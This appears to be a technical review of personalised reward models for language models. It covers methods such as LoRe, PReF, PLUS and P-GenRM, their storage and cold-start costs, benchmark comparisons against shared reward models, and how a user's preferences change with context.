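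The update formula is explicit, so the system doesn't need the repeated optimisation of ordinary fine-tuning. In the researchers' timings, it was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the history from the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. One weakness is that the updates add up, so a choice from last year counts as much as one from this morning, and a user whose tastes have reversed ends up with no adjustment. The researchers tested the method only on constructed users, whose choices follow fixed rules.

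### Storage and cold start

If a service has 1,000 users and a low-rank reward model with five shared dimensions, it stores one network and five weights for each user, or 5,000 weights in total. If it used a separate model for each user, it would store 1,000 networks.

In the LoRe experiments, the frozen reward model has about 8 billion parameters and represents each response as 4,096 numbers. The added layer turns those into five scores and needs 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters. With five weights for each of 1,000 users, Bose and colleagues' formula gives 25,480 trained numbers in total. At two bytes per parameter, the frozen model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 separate copies would take up about 16 terabytes.

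That comparison can overstate the storage separate models need, because a developer could also share the frozen network and give each user only a personal final layer of 4,096 weights. For 1,000 users, that is about 4.1 million numbers, few enough to store on a phone. Storage therefore doesn't rule out this kind of separate model, but a lack of data might, because a few choices can't determine 4,096 weights.

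| Method | Kept for each user | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | a network, or at least its final layer | typically thousands of choices |
| Personalised RLHF | about 41,000 numbers in the summary experiment | nothing for the default; choices and more training for an offset |
| Variational preference learning | 512 numbers, or the choices behind them | a few labelled choices |
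| LoRe | 5 weights in this example | a few labelled choices |
| PReF | 5 weights in this example | 10–20 answers to selected questions |
| PAL | one weight per prototype | a few labelled choices; none for the average |
| MiCRo | any context the service wants to reuse | instructions or other context |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 2 weights | a few labelled choices |
| PLUS | a written summary | past conversations |
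| Past choices in the prompt | the choices | a few labelled choices |
| Test-time training | the choices, or a running total of the updates | a few labelled choices |

A chart in *One Adapts to Any* shows the number of trained parameters growing with the number of users for LoRe and PAL but staying constant for variational preference learning. Variational preference learning still has to store information about each user, but the chart leaves this out because the method treats it as an input rather than a parameter. For 1,000 users, storing a vector of 512 numbers each takes 512,000 numbers, about 100 times the 5,000 that LoRe needs at five weights per user.

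Cold start, the problem of serving a new user with little or no data about them, is harder to solve than storage. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can sort users into at most 2ⁿ types. In Bose and colleagues' experiment on PRISM, new users supplied just under four comparisons each, enough to distinguish at most 16 types even if everyone chose consistently. Ten comparisons could distinguish up to 1,024. The numbers are lower in practice because real choices are noisy and many questions are uninformative. PReF learns more from each answer by selecting each question, but users have to answer a questionnaire before they benefit.

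Until a new user has supplied some information, every method uses a default, and the defaults differ. In the earlier example with three users like Priya for every one like Karl, the user-agnostic term in personalised RLHF fits the pooled choices, which puts response A 0.66 points ahead of B. Starting a low-rank reward model from the average of existing users' weights puts A 0.75 points ahead. Meta Reward Modeling chooses w₀ for how well the model fits users after their first step, so the gap it gives needn't match either of these. Under each method, all new users get the same scores, as they would from a shared reward model.

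### From a personalised score to an answer

A personalised reward model scores responses but doesn't generate them. *One Adapts to Any* tests how well its method predicts users' choices, and leaves open how much of the benefit carries over to generated text. Developers can use these scores to produce answers in several ways.

*Training a policy for each user* repeats the last step of ordinary RLHF with r_u as the reward. Every user needs their own reinforcement learning run and their own language model. Even if each run took one hour on one processor, training for a million users would take a million processor-hours, and the company would have to repeat every run whenever it replaced the underlying model.

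One policy can serve every user if it takes the user's vector z as an input. Poddar and colleagues train such a policy by drawing many values of z from the prior and rewarding the policy according to r(x,y,z) for each one. At deployment, the policy receives the z that the encoder inferred for the current user. Personalised RLHF trains this kind of policy directly.

Low-rank reward models allow a compromise, which is to train one policy for each shared dimension and mix them. Suppose the user's weights sum to 1 and developers train every policy with the same penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal policy for user u is then

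π_u(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^λ_u1 × … × π_J(y|x)^λ_uJ

Suppose the concision policy produces response A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the formality policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. The mixture produces A 81% of the time with Priya's LoRe weights of (0.8, 0.2), and 34% of the time with Karl's. Five dimensions would need five language models, however many users there are, and the service would have to run all five for every answer. The formula is exact for whole responses, but language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and mixing them token by token is only an approximation.

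*Choosing the best of several samples* requires no extra policies. A shared language model writes several responses, the personalised reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This method can only select from what the language model already tends to write. If about 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, an estimate based on Zhang, Milli and colleagues' sampling figures, then generating 16 samples for a user who wants such an answer would produce at least one only 48% of the time. Prompting for diverse responses should raise that chance.

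At each step of generating a response, *steering decoding* raises the probability of tokens that seem likely to lead to a higher personal score. Shenfeld and colleagues favour methods of this sort because they don't change the language model's weights. However, the system must estimate the score of an unfinished response, and reward models are usually trained on finished ones. It also needs the language model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models don't always provide.

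*Conditioning the prompt* means describing the user to the language model in words. Nam and colleagues put PLUS summaries into GPT-4o's prompt and compared the answers with its default ones, using two prompts for each of 308 PRISM participants outside the training data. The personalised answers won 72% of the comparisons. The participants never saw the answers, which were judged by another reward model that was given what the participants had said they wanted in a survey. The personalised reward model is used to train the summariser but not when GPT-4o writes, so the result depends on how well GPT-4o follows the summary.

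For a service with millions of users, prompt conditioning and a single policy that takes the user's vector as input are the most practical methods, since one language model serves everyone and each answer takes little more compute than usual. Best-of-several sampling and steered decoding are also feasible, but they need extra compute for every answer. A low-rank reward model suits these two methods well, because a million users' weights on five dimensions take up only about 20 megabytes. Separate policies make sense for a few large groups or a few customers who will pay for them.

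Written summaries also remain usable when a company replaces its models, whereas a user's weights only work with the φ they were fitted to. A retrained network may learn the sum and difference of concision and formality instead of the two qualities themselves, and Priya's stored weights of (2, 0.5) would then produce the wrong scores for her. The company would have to refit her weights, which requires either her original choices or new ones.

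## Benchmark comparisons of shared and personalised reward models

Fitting weights for each user is worthwhile only if they predict that user's choices better than a shared reward model does. Researchers usually test this with reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher; random guessing gives 50%. Published results differ on which kind of model does better, even when the datasets have the same name.

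### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison whose results favour personalisation. They tested eight methods on two datasets with simulated users, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, and on five annotators' choices between Reddit summaries. The table gives each method's reward accuracy, in percent, with the largest training sets. Group preference optimisation trains an extra network to predict a user's choices from a few examples.

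| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model, no further training | 51 | 62 | 65 |
| Shared model | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| User's identifier added to the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Three of the user's past choices added to the prompt | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Variational preference learning | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Group preference optimisation | 51 | 81 | 59 |
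| Separate model for each user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| User embeddings, as in personalised RLHF | 86 | 88 | 68 |

The widely quoted 36-point gap comes from P-SOUPS, where user embeddings scored 86% and a bare identifier scored 50%. The shared model could do no better than chance on P-SOUPS because the simulated users hold opposing preferences. Separate models were a strong baseline on both simulated datasets, but user embeddings beat them by up to 6 points, presumably because users share some standards that one network can learn from all of them.

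The advantage was much smaller on real people's choices. On the Reddit summaries, embeddings scored 4 points higher than the shared model, and separate models scored 2 points lower than the shared model. The off-the-shelf reward model, which had not been trained on these annotators' choices, beat every method except embeddings, so the shared model was not a strong one. Always predicting the majority's choice would have scored about 85%, and a better-trained shared model might have closed the 4-point gap without information about who was choosing.

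The Reddit results also show the crossover from the pooling sketch. With the smallest training set, the shared model scored 59%, embeddings 57% and separate models 56%. With ten times as much data, embeddings scored 66% and the shared model 60%.

Average accuracy does not show which users gain most from personalisation. For the one Personal-LLM user who regularly disagreed with the others, the shared model predicted 35% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. A separate model, the simpler method, predicted 71% correctly, while user embeddings, which had the best average accuracy, predicted 57%. Variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the shared model for all eight users, to two decimal places, which is the pattern posterior collapse would produce.

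Personalising a reward model to a new simulated user took little data. With 30 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user, group preference optimisation scored 83%, compared with 85% for a separate model trained on all of that user's data. The shared model scored 74%, and using the model of the most similar existing user did no better. These simulated users never contradict themselves, so 30 of their comparisons carry more information than 30 from a person.

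### Losses on safety and reasoning tests

Dong and colleagues also checked whether training on users' preferences damages a reward model's other abilities. They trained the off-the-shelf reward model further on each dataset, then tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is generally accepted as better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
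|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 |
| P-SOUPS, shared model | 70 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82 | 77 |
| Personal-LLM, shared model | 83 | 75 |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88 | 83 |
| Reddit summaries, shared model | 87 | 83 |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93 | 84 |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax" of up to 20%. The name is misleading, because the shared model lost more than the separate models did on every dataset. Training on these preferences seems to cause the losses, whether or not the model is given the users' identities. Contradictory choices may increase the losses. On P-SOUPS, the shared model learned nothing useful about the users and still lost 22 points on safety.

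Separate models lost 10 points on safety there, which is a serious drop. The figure is presumably an average over users, so one user's model could have lost far more.

### Gains reported for PReF, PLUS and P-GenRM

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their low-rank reward model, on two datasets in which language models made all the choices. Attributes has 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as preferring concise and humorous answers, and the second dataset is a modified version of PRISM. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, responses generated with PReF had a win rate more than 25% higher than those generated with a shared reward model on Attributes, and about 10% higher on the modified PRISM, with a language model as the judge.

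Twenty-eight volunteers also compared PReF's answers with GPT-4o's default ones and preferred PReF's 67% of the time. However, PReF selected each answer from a large pool of rewrites, and the study didn't test the answers a shared reward model would have selected from the same pool. Some of the preference for PReF's answers may therefore come from having many answers to choose from.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS, the method that writes a summary of each user, improved reward accuracy by 11–77% over a shared model in tests with simulated users. With the cat and dog lovers, the shared model did no better than chance, while PLUS was almost always right. On a harder dataset, where simulated users valued different combinations of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, PLUS raised accuracy from 56.3% to 62.5%, a relative gain of 11%.

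Nam and colleagues also tested PLUS on the real choices in PRISM, where its gains nearly disappeared. For participants whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS scored 62.9% and the ordinary shared model 59.8%. Distributional preference learning, which also gives every user the same ranking, scored 61.8%, so personalisation added about one percentage point. For new participants, PLUS scored lowest, at 59.7%, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary shared model and 65.3% for distributional preference learning. A reward model given the new participants' survey answers about what they wanted scored 62.3%, also below both shared models.

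The strongest evidence for personalisation on real choices comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model is a language model that reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria for the current prompt, and then scores each response against the list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark combines data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots.

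Among models with 8 billion parameters, the shared model scored 63.3% on the PRISM part, while group preference optimisation, variational preference learning and PAL scored between 56% and 59%. Adding Ryan and colleagues' written personas to a fine-tuned reward model gave 62.8%, no better than the shared model. P-GenRM scored 65.3%, and 68.1% when it averaged 24 ratings, 16 based on the user's own choices and eight on those of similar users. On Chatbot Arena, the shared model scored 67.2%, the model with personas 69.8%, and P-GenRM 72.7%, or 75.9% with averaging.

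P-GenRM uses information about the user, but unlike the shared model, it also reasons in writing before it scores. Averaging many ratings might also help a shared model that reasons this way. Two other results from Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the user's history does matter. OpenAI's o3, which they prompted but did not train, scored 56.3% on PRISM by default and 63.9% when given information about the user and instructions for using it. P-GenRM scored 57.7% when it averaged eight ratings based only on similar users' choices, and 65.8% when the eight ratings were based on the user's own choices. The second gap probably overstates the benefit of the user's history, because someone else's history might mislead the model more than no history would.

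The o3 result also shows how useful pooled data can be. A far smaller network, trained on other people's choices and given no information about the user, did about as well as o3 did when given the user's history.

### Tests in which shared models win

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Dong and colleagues. They retrained six personalisation methods, some in two versions, on small open networks. They tested most of them on people outside the training data, after fitting each method to a few of those people's choices. The table gives the most relevant reward accuracies, in percent.

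| Reward model | Reddit summaries | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 73.7 | 77.9 | 85.0 |
| PAL | 87.0 | – | 53.8 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 66.0 | 65.6 |
| Small separate network for each user | 76.8 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7 | 68.4 | 43.6 |

On PRISM, the shared model beat every personalised one, and their accuracies ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. Rezk and colleagues add that LoRe's published code did not reproduce its originally reported advantage over a shared model.

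But the test was small, because Rezk and colleagues used only part of PRISM's test data to save computation. Their percentages are consistent with 139 pairs, one for each new user, over three training runs. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error on 77.9% is about 7 points. The shared model's lead over PReF is five pairs and could easily be due to chance, but its 12-point lead over LoRe is less likely to be. The shared model also came first on the full test data.

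On Reddit, by contrast, PAL beat the shared model by 13 points and LoRe by 9. Users supplied far more data there, with about 2,100 comparisons from each training user and 100 from each new user, compared with about 22 and 15 in PRISM. As the pooling sketch predicts, the small separate networks, which learn only from the user's own data, beat the shared model on Reddit but were close to guessing on PRISM.

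The Reddit choices may also have been unusually easy to personalise. Rezk and colleagues describe them as "binary stylistic preferences" and trained on ten users. Both details resemble the earlier test of personalised RLHF, which used a rule that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. If Rezk and colleagues' data follow the same rule and the new users divide in the same proportions, a shared model should be right about 70% of the time, close to the 73.7% they found. PAL's 87% would be remarkably high for real choices, since the best method in Dong and colleagues' test scored 68% with a network dozens of times larger.

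#### What PReF did on PRISM

PReF scored 74.3% on PRISM, below the shared model, which seems to contradict the clear gains that Shenfeld and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Rezk and colleagues give two explanations that don't quite agree. In one passage they write that Shenfeld and colleagues evaluated PReF on PERSONA, a different dataset, and admitted failing on PRISM, but in an appendix they describe the data as PRISM with synthetic additions.

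The appendix is right. Shenfeld and colleagues took the profiles of about 1,500 real participants and 2,262 contentious prompts from PRISM. For each prompt, they had a language model rewrite one of PRISM's answers to suit a randomly chosen participant. They then gave a language model the profiles of 50 participants, one at a time, and had it choose between the two versions as each person would. This procedure comes from PERSONA. The training data that Rezk and colleagues found in PReF's code had exactly 50 choices for each pair, and its 1,809 pairs match the 80% of prompts that Shenfeld and colleagues set aside for training.

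Shenfeld and colleagues took the people and prompts from PRISM, but none of the choices. They explained that PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, which PRISM almost never provides. They did not report that PReF failed on the original choices. Their result shows that PReF can recover the tastes a language model attributes to a profile when the pairs are written to reveal those tastes. Only Rezk and colleagues' figure concerns what PRISM participants chose.

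#### Why shared models score 78% or 63%

Zhang, Lin and colleagues' shared model scored 63.3% on PRISM, and Rezk and colleagues' scored 77.9% with a network one-sixteenth the size. The scores differ partly because PersonalRewardBench leaves out the easy pairs. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five comparisons and prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation. They dropped pairs to which the participant had given nearly equal ratings, then had five language models judge the remaining pairs and kept those on which the five disagreed most. This last step removes pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, because all five judges agree on them.

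Filtering out pairs with a clear winner can lower a shared model's score a lot, even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose half of all pairs have a clear winner, and a shared model gets 93% of those right and 63% of the others. Its score falls from 78% on the whole set to 63% after filtering.

But filtering can't be the whole explanation, because Nam and colleagues didn't use that filter and their shared model still scored only 59.8–62.9%, with a network of the same family and size as Rezk and colleagues'. Training details seem to matter at least as much. Of Rezk and colleagues' two shared models, the one that reached 77.9% computes its score from the network's state at the last token of the response. The other averages scores over all the tokens, and it reached 62.1% on PRISM. When Rezk and colleagues copied LoRe's original setup, which trains only one layer on top of a frozen network,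 accuracy was 55.6%.

Changing how the network computes its score changed the shared model's accuracy by 16 points, more than the gap between most of the methods in these papers. The choice of test pairs and the 7-point margin of error could also account for part of the difference, so an accuracy reported in one paper can't serve as a baseline for a method in another.

### Accuracy and the quality of the text

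A reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models do this when used to steer decoding. They first checked whether the combined score from the language model and the reward model still ranked the chosen response above the rejected one.

Reward models' accuracy often did not hold up when they were combined with the language model. On PRISM, the shared model's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 64.5%, about the same as variational preference learning at 64–66%. PReF's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 57–59%. The exception was LoRe on the Reddit summaries, which stayed at 81%, compared with 62–65% for the language model alone. Across methods on the Reddit data, the rank correlation between accuracy before and after combining was only 0.08–0.31, where 1 would mean the methods ranked in the same order and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

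Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles so that they could compare generated text with something the user wrote. The chosen response in each pair is the author's own title, and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar abstract. They scored generated titles by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a title shares with the author's own.

| Source of guidance | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 3B language model | ROUGE-1, 7B language model |
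|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Author's relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The shared model and LoRe differed by almost 20 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Retrieved examples of the author's own work beat every reward-guided method when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters, but not when it was smaller. At 1.5 billion parameters, for example, retrieved examples scored 44.0 and the best reward-guided method scored 45.5.

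This is good evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that all reward models are equally useful. Reward guidance raised the 7B model's score by only half a point over no guidance, so it was hardly changing the titles, whichever reward model was used. Training a policy on the rewards, or picking the best of several finished titles, might distinguish good reward models from bad ones. Rezk and colleagues ruled out both options as too resource-intensive or too slow for personalisation.

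Personalisation can also add little on Pref-LaMP. The wrong title comes from another researcher's paper, so it usually fits the abstract worse in anyone's judgement, and a shared model can find the right title by matching it to the abstract. No two authors in the data judge the same pair and disagree. Personalised models could at best tie with the shared one, and one variant of LoRe did, at 85.0%.

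In Dong and colleagues' test, a language model that used retrieved examples to predict choices did no better than guessing. It had to work out what distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whereas a model writing a title can simply imitate the examples. Dong and colleagues also used an older 7B model, and they attribute the result to its limited ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

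### Reading the results side by side

The next table compares the best personalised model with the best shared model in each test. I've counted distributional preference learning and off-the-shelf reward models as shared, because they give every user the same ranking.

| Test | Whose choices | Comparisons per user | Lead of the best personalised model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (Dong) | 6 simulated users | thousands | +35 |
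| Personal-LLM (Dong) | 8 reward models | thousands | +14 |
| Reddit summaries (Dong) | 5 annotators | thousands | +3 |
| Reddit summaries (Rezk) | 41 users, possibly following a rule | about 2,100 in training, 100 if new | +13 |
| Pref-LaMP (Rezk) | 611 researchers | about 49 | 0 |
| PRISM (Rezk) | 1,371 participants | 22 in training, 15 if new | −4 |
| PRISM, known users (Nam) | about 1,000 participants | five conversations | +1 |
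| PRISM, new users (Nam) | 308 participants | up to six conversations | −3 |
| PRISM, filtered (P-GenRM) | 723 participants | median 22 | +2, or +5 with averaging |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered (P-GenRM) | 131 visitors | median 7 | +5, or +9 with averaging |

Personalised reward models show large gains over shared ones when a rule, a prompt or another model generates the choices. These simulated users are perfectly consistent, and researchers often designed them to disagree. When people are known to have made the choices, the personalised model's lead ranges from −4 to +5 points before averaging. Having a lot of data per user doesn't guarantee a large gain. Dong and colleagues' five annotators each supplied thousands of comparisons, but personalisation gained only 3 points, perhaps because the annotators had little to disagree about.

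Chatbot Arena has the largest gain on real choices despite having the least data per user. Methods that estimate a user's weights from scratch did badly there, as the pooling sketch would predict. P-GenRM may need fewer choices from each user because a language model has already learned much about which tastes go together. The Chatbot Arena result is less certain than the PRISM result because the test set has only 89 users and the standard errors are about 2 points.

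Filtering favours personalised models by removing the pairs that a shared model can easily predict. It also keeps pairs in which the two answers are about equally good, where a user might choose differently the next day. If people repeat only about two-thirds of their choices, as in the small study of ChatGPT users described earlier, no model could get far above 70 or 80% on such data, and P-GenRM's 68% on PRISM may be closer to the limit than it looks.

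The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to score the Pref-LaMP titles it had guided against unguided ones. The shared model scored its own titles higher 99.9% of the time and LoRe did so 74% of the time, although the two models' titles matched the real ones equally well. With the 7B language model, another method, GenARM, won 99.8% of these comparisons, but its titles shared slightly fewer words with the real ones than unguided titles did. When the same reward model guides and judges the text, the win rate mostly measures how well the system optimised that model's score.

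### Personalized RewardBench

In most of these tests, a reward model can do well by recognising the generally better answer, without knowing anything about the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Personalized RewardBench* by writing pairs in which both answers are good but only one suits the user.

The benchmark is built from 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that followed the list and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided it. Human raters marked both out of 5. The chosen answers averaged 4.9 or more for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 for addressing the user's list, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

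The pairs of chosen and rejected answers isolate personal criteria well but not completely. Rejected answers about society scored 0.67 points lower on helpfulness than chosen ones, so general quality still partly distinguishes the two. A simple classifier using only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" could tell chosen answers from rejected ones 61–65% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the main test, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, but it had also written the answers, which may have helped it recognise them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 74% across the three subjects. Ma and colleagues conclude that the best reward models struggle with personal preferences, but the main test withheld the users' profiles, so the models had to guess each user's preferences from the question alone.

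A score of 76% under those conditions mostly reflects the overlap between personal wishes and ordinary good advice. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted the answer to cover communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer recommended a structured conversation with the supervisor, and the rejected one gave narrow technical advice. Many people would prefer the chosen answer without knowing who had asked. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it was given the user's list of criteria, so the criteria are enough to identify the chosen answer in nearly every pair.

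Working out the criteria from a user's history was much harder. Pasting past questions into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from the history, which recovered the lost accuracy and often added a small gain. They also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without a written profile of the user. The profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B network but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B one.

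The benchmark has only one question per user, so methods have no earlier choices by the same user to learn from. It therefore can't show whether a method improves as choices accumulate or whether a user's tastes carry over to another question. Ma and colleagues had to alter some methods to run them. In PAL, they replaced each user's learned weights with a network that predicts them from the user's recent posts. And because no two users ask the same question, no two users disagree about the same pair. A shared model that predicted every list correctly from the question could score close to 100%, which would be impossible on P-SOUPS.

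Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the text generated with it. They used six general reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train a small language model. Another language model judged the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and judged quality was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. The correlations for PersonalRewardBench were lower, at 0.03–0.14, but with six models even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The least accurate of the six reward models led to the second-best text in both uses.

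## How one person's preferences change with the situation

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchPreS* that an AI assistant with long-term memory must judge whether a remembered preference suits the recipient and the task. In their example, the assistant has recorded that a user likes jokes, emojis and playful language in everyday chat, but the user now needs a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file a document.

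A personalised reward model accounts for who made each choice, but if it gives each person a fixed profile, the situation in which they chose remains hidden context. Suppose a user's weight on humour is +1 in chat and −1 in formal letters, and a quarter of their recorded choices concern letters while the rest concern chat. A model that gives the user a single weight learns roughly the average, 0.5, and so rewards jokes in formal letters.

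The shared part of a personalised reward model could learn from other people's choices that jokes don't belong in court filings, because its scores depend on the prompt. But those choices don't help when one person's preferences change with the situation in ways peculiar to them. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants her papers with Dr. Chen to stress classical methods, because the two have argued about this before, and her papers with Dr. Park to embrace computational ones. The model can learn which methods she wants with each co-author only from her own history.

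### Averaging over topics

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) proves a theorem about what averaging does to one user's data. The user's prompts come from k topics. Each prompt is represented by a list of d numbers, equal to its topic's centre, μ_j, plus noise with variance of at most σ² per number. The centres are at least r apart, where r is much larger than σ.

Pooling averages all m of the user's past prompts, which estimates the overall mean μ̄. For a new prompt on topic j, the expected squared error of that estimate is

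‖μ̄ − μ_j‖² + V/m

where V is the noise variance of a single prompt, averaged over topics. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. Retrieval instead averages within each topic and uses the topic whose centre is nearest to the new prompt. If every topic has enough examples, the error is at most

dσ²/n_j + 4δr²

where n_j is the number of past prompts on topic j, and δ limits the probability of picking the wrong topic. The fixed bias has gone, and what remains is mostly noise.

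The table shows the size of the effect in the humour example. It gives the expected squared error in the user's weight on humour in formal letters, assuming that retrieval always finds the right topic. As in the pooling sketch, each choice counts as a reading with noise variance 4.

| Choices in total | Average of all choices | Average of choices about letters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 2.35 | 0.40 |
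| 400 | 2.26 | 0.04 |

Averaging all of a user's choices works better when there are very few of them, and splitting them by topic works better from the sixth choice onwards. This is the same crossover as between shared and separate models, but within one person. If the two weights differed by 0.4 instead of 2, the crossover would come at about 133 choices. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, so splitting them by topic would help if the participant's preferences changed a lot between topics and hurt if they changed only a little.

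The theorem covers only the prompts, so it carries over to the user's preferences only if they are stable within a topic and the prompt reveals the topic. The researcher's request would probably include Dr. Chen's name, but the teacher who typed the same question about photosynthesis on Monday and Tuesday would get the same retrieved choices on both days. The result also depends on the topics being far apart, because more data locates their centres precisely but can't settle which topic a prompt halfway between them belongs to.

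Yu and colleagues built on this idea with a method that uses 42 attributes, such as formal, concise and empathetic. For each past choice, it searches for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most raise a language model's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses that prompt's attributes. Because it relies on a single past prompt, the noise doesn't average out as it does in the theorem.

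With three language models, this method predicted 66–67% of held-out PRISM choices, compared with 55–59% when the same models had the user's history in the prompt. It also beat a version that applied one set of attributes to all of a user's prompts, the comparison closest to the theorem. However, each run covered only ten users with about four test comparisons each, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare the method with a shared reward model.

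Some users' preferences appear to shift with the situation. One user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam revision. Two choices can't establish a shift, though, because people often choose differently when they see the same pair of responses again.

### Stating the context before judging

Retrieval leaves the situation implicit in a set of similar prompts. The alternative is to describe the situation in words. Pitis and colleagues set out this approach for language models in 2024 and called it context-aware preference modelling. The system first specifies a context, such as "the reader is a court clerk", and then scores the responses for that context.

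They split the resulting error into two parts. Let Δ_c be the true gap in utility between two responses in the true context c, let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate of that gap, and let Δ̂_ĉ be its estimate in the context ĉ that it guessed. Then

total error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first part comes from misjudging the responses when the context is known, and the second from inferring the wrong context. Suppose that for a court clerk, the formal letter is truly 4 points better than the jokey one. Given the clerk as context, the model would put the gap at 3. But it infers that the letter is for a friend, and for a friend it scores the jokey letter 2 points higher. Misjudgement contributes 1 point to the bound (the difference between 4 and 3), and the wrong context contributes 5 (the difference between 3 and −2).

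A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but the context itself is harder to guess. With no context, all the difficulty lies in judging. When the context specifies the best response, judging is trivial, but finding that context is as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues suspect that there are far fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses, in which case annotators might help more by describing contexts than by ranking more responses.

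A dataset of reversible preferences, in which the better response depends on the context, tests how well models judge responses once they know that context. Without it, a model can only guess, and accuracy was about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion and 75% when given a description of the user's scenario. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such data reached 98.5% with the criterion and 96% with the scenario. These scores are probably higher than they would be in real situations, because GPT-4 Turbo had written the dataset to be easy to judge once the context was known.

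The fine-tuned model was less accurate with a user profile than with a description of the occasion. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test set to suit five invented user profiles, and the model matched 80% of these labels when it received the profile and 53% when it didn't. It matched 64% when the profile was inferred from two of the user's choices and 76% when it was inferred from 32.

Guessing the context was harder than judging responses once the context was given. For 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, but adding that context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%. The 91% figure is inflated because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it.

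### Changing how much a feature matters

Context-aware preference modelling allows a person's preferences to differ in any way between contexts. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes a narrower model, in which context changes how much each feature matters but the underlying preference stays fixed. In the paper's example, a kitchen robot can pass over the stove when it is off but should keep its distance when the stove is hot, even though the owner values safety equally in both cases.

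The model replaces each feature, such as distance from the stove, with a calibrated feature that also depends on the state of the room. A simple version for a stove with heat h and a robot at distance d, both between 0 and 1, is

calibrated distance = 1 − h(1 − d)

With the stove off, this feature equals 1 wherever the robot is. At full heat, it equals d, the robot's distance from the stove. Suppose the owner gives it a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1. The direct route passes the stove at distance 0.2 with speed 1, and the detour keeps a distance of 1 with speed 0.5. With the stove off, the direct route scores 4 and the detour 3.5. At full heat, the direct route scores 1.6 and the detour still scores 3.5. Heating the stove therefore makes the detour the better route, with the owner's weights unchanged.

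In practice the robot has to learn the calibrated features. It shows a person two scenes and asks in which one the robot better respects a single feature. If the feature is distance from a laptop, the person would choose a scene with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. The robot can then learn a new owner's feature weights from ordinary comparisons, without relearning what heat or a full mug implies for each feature.

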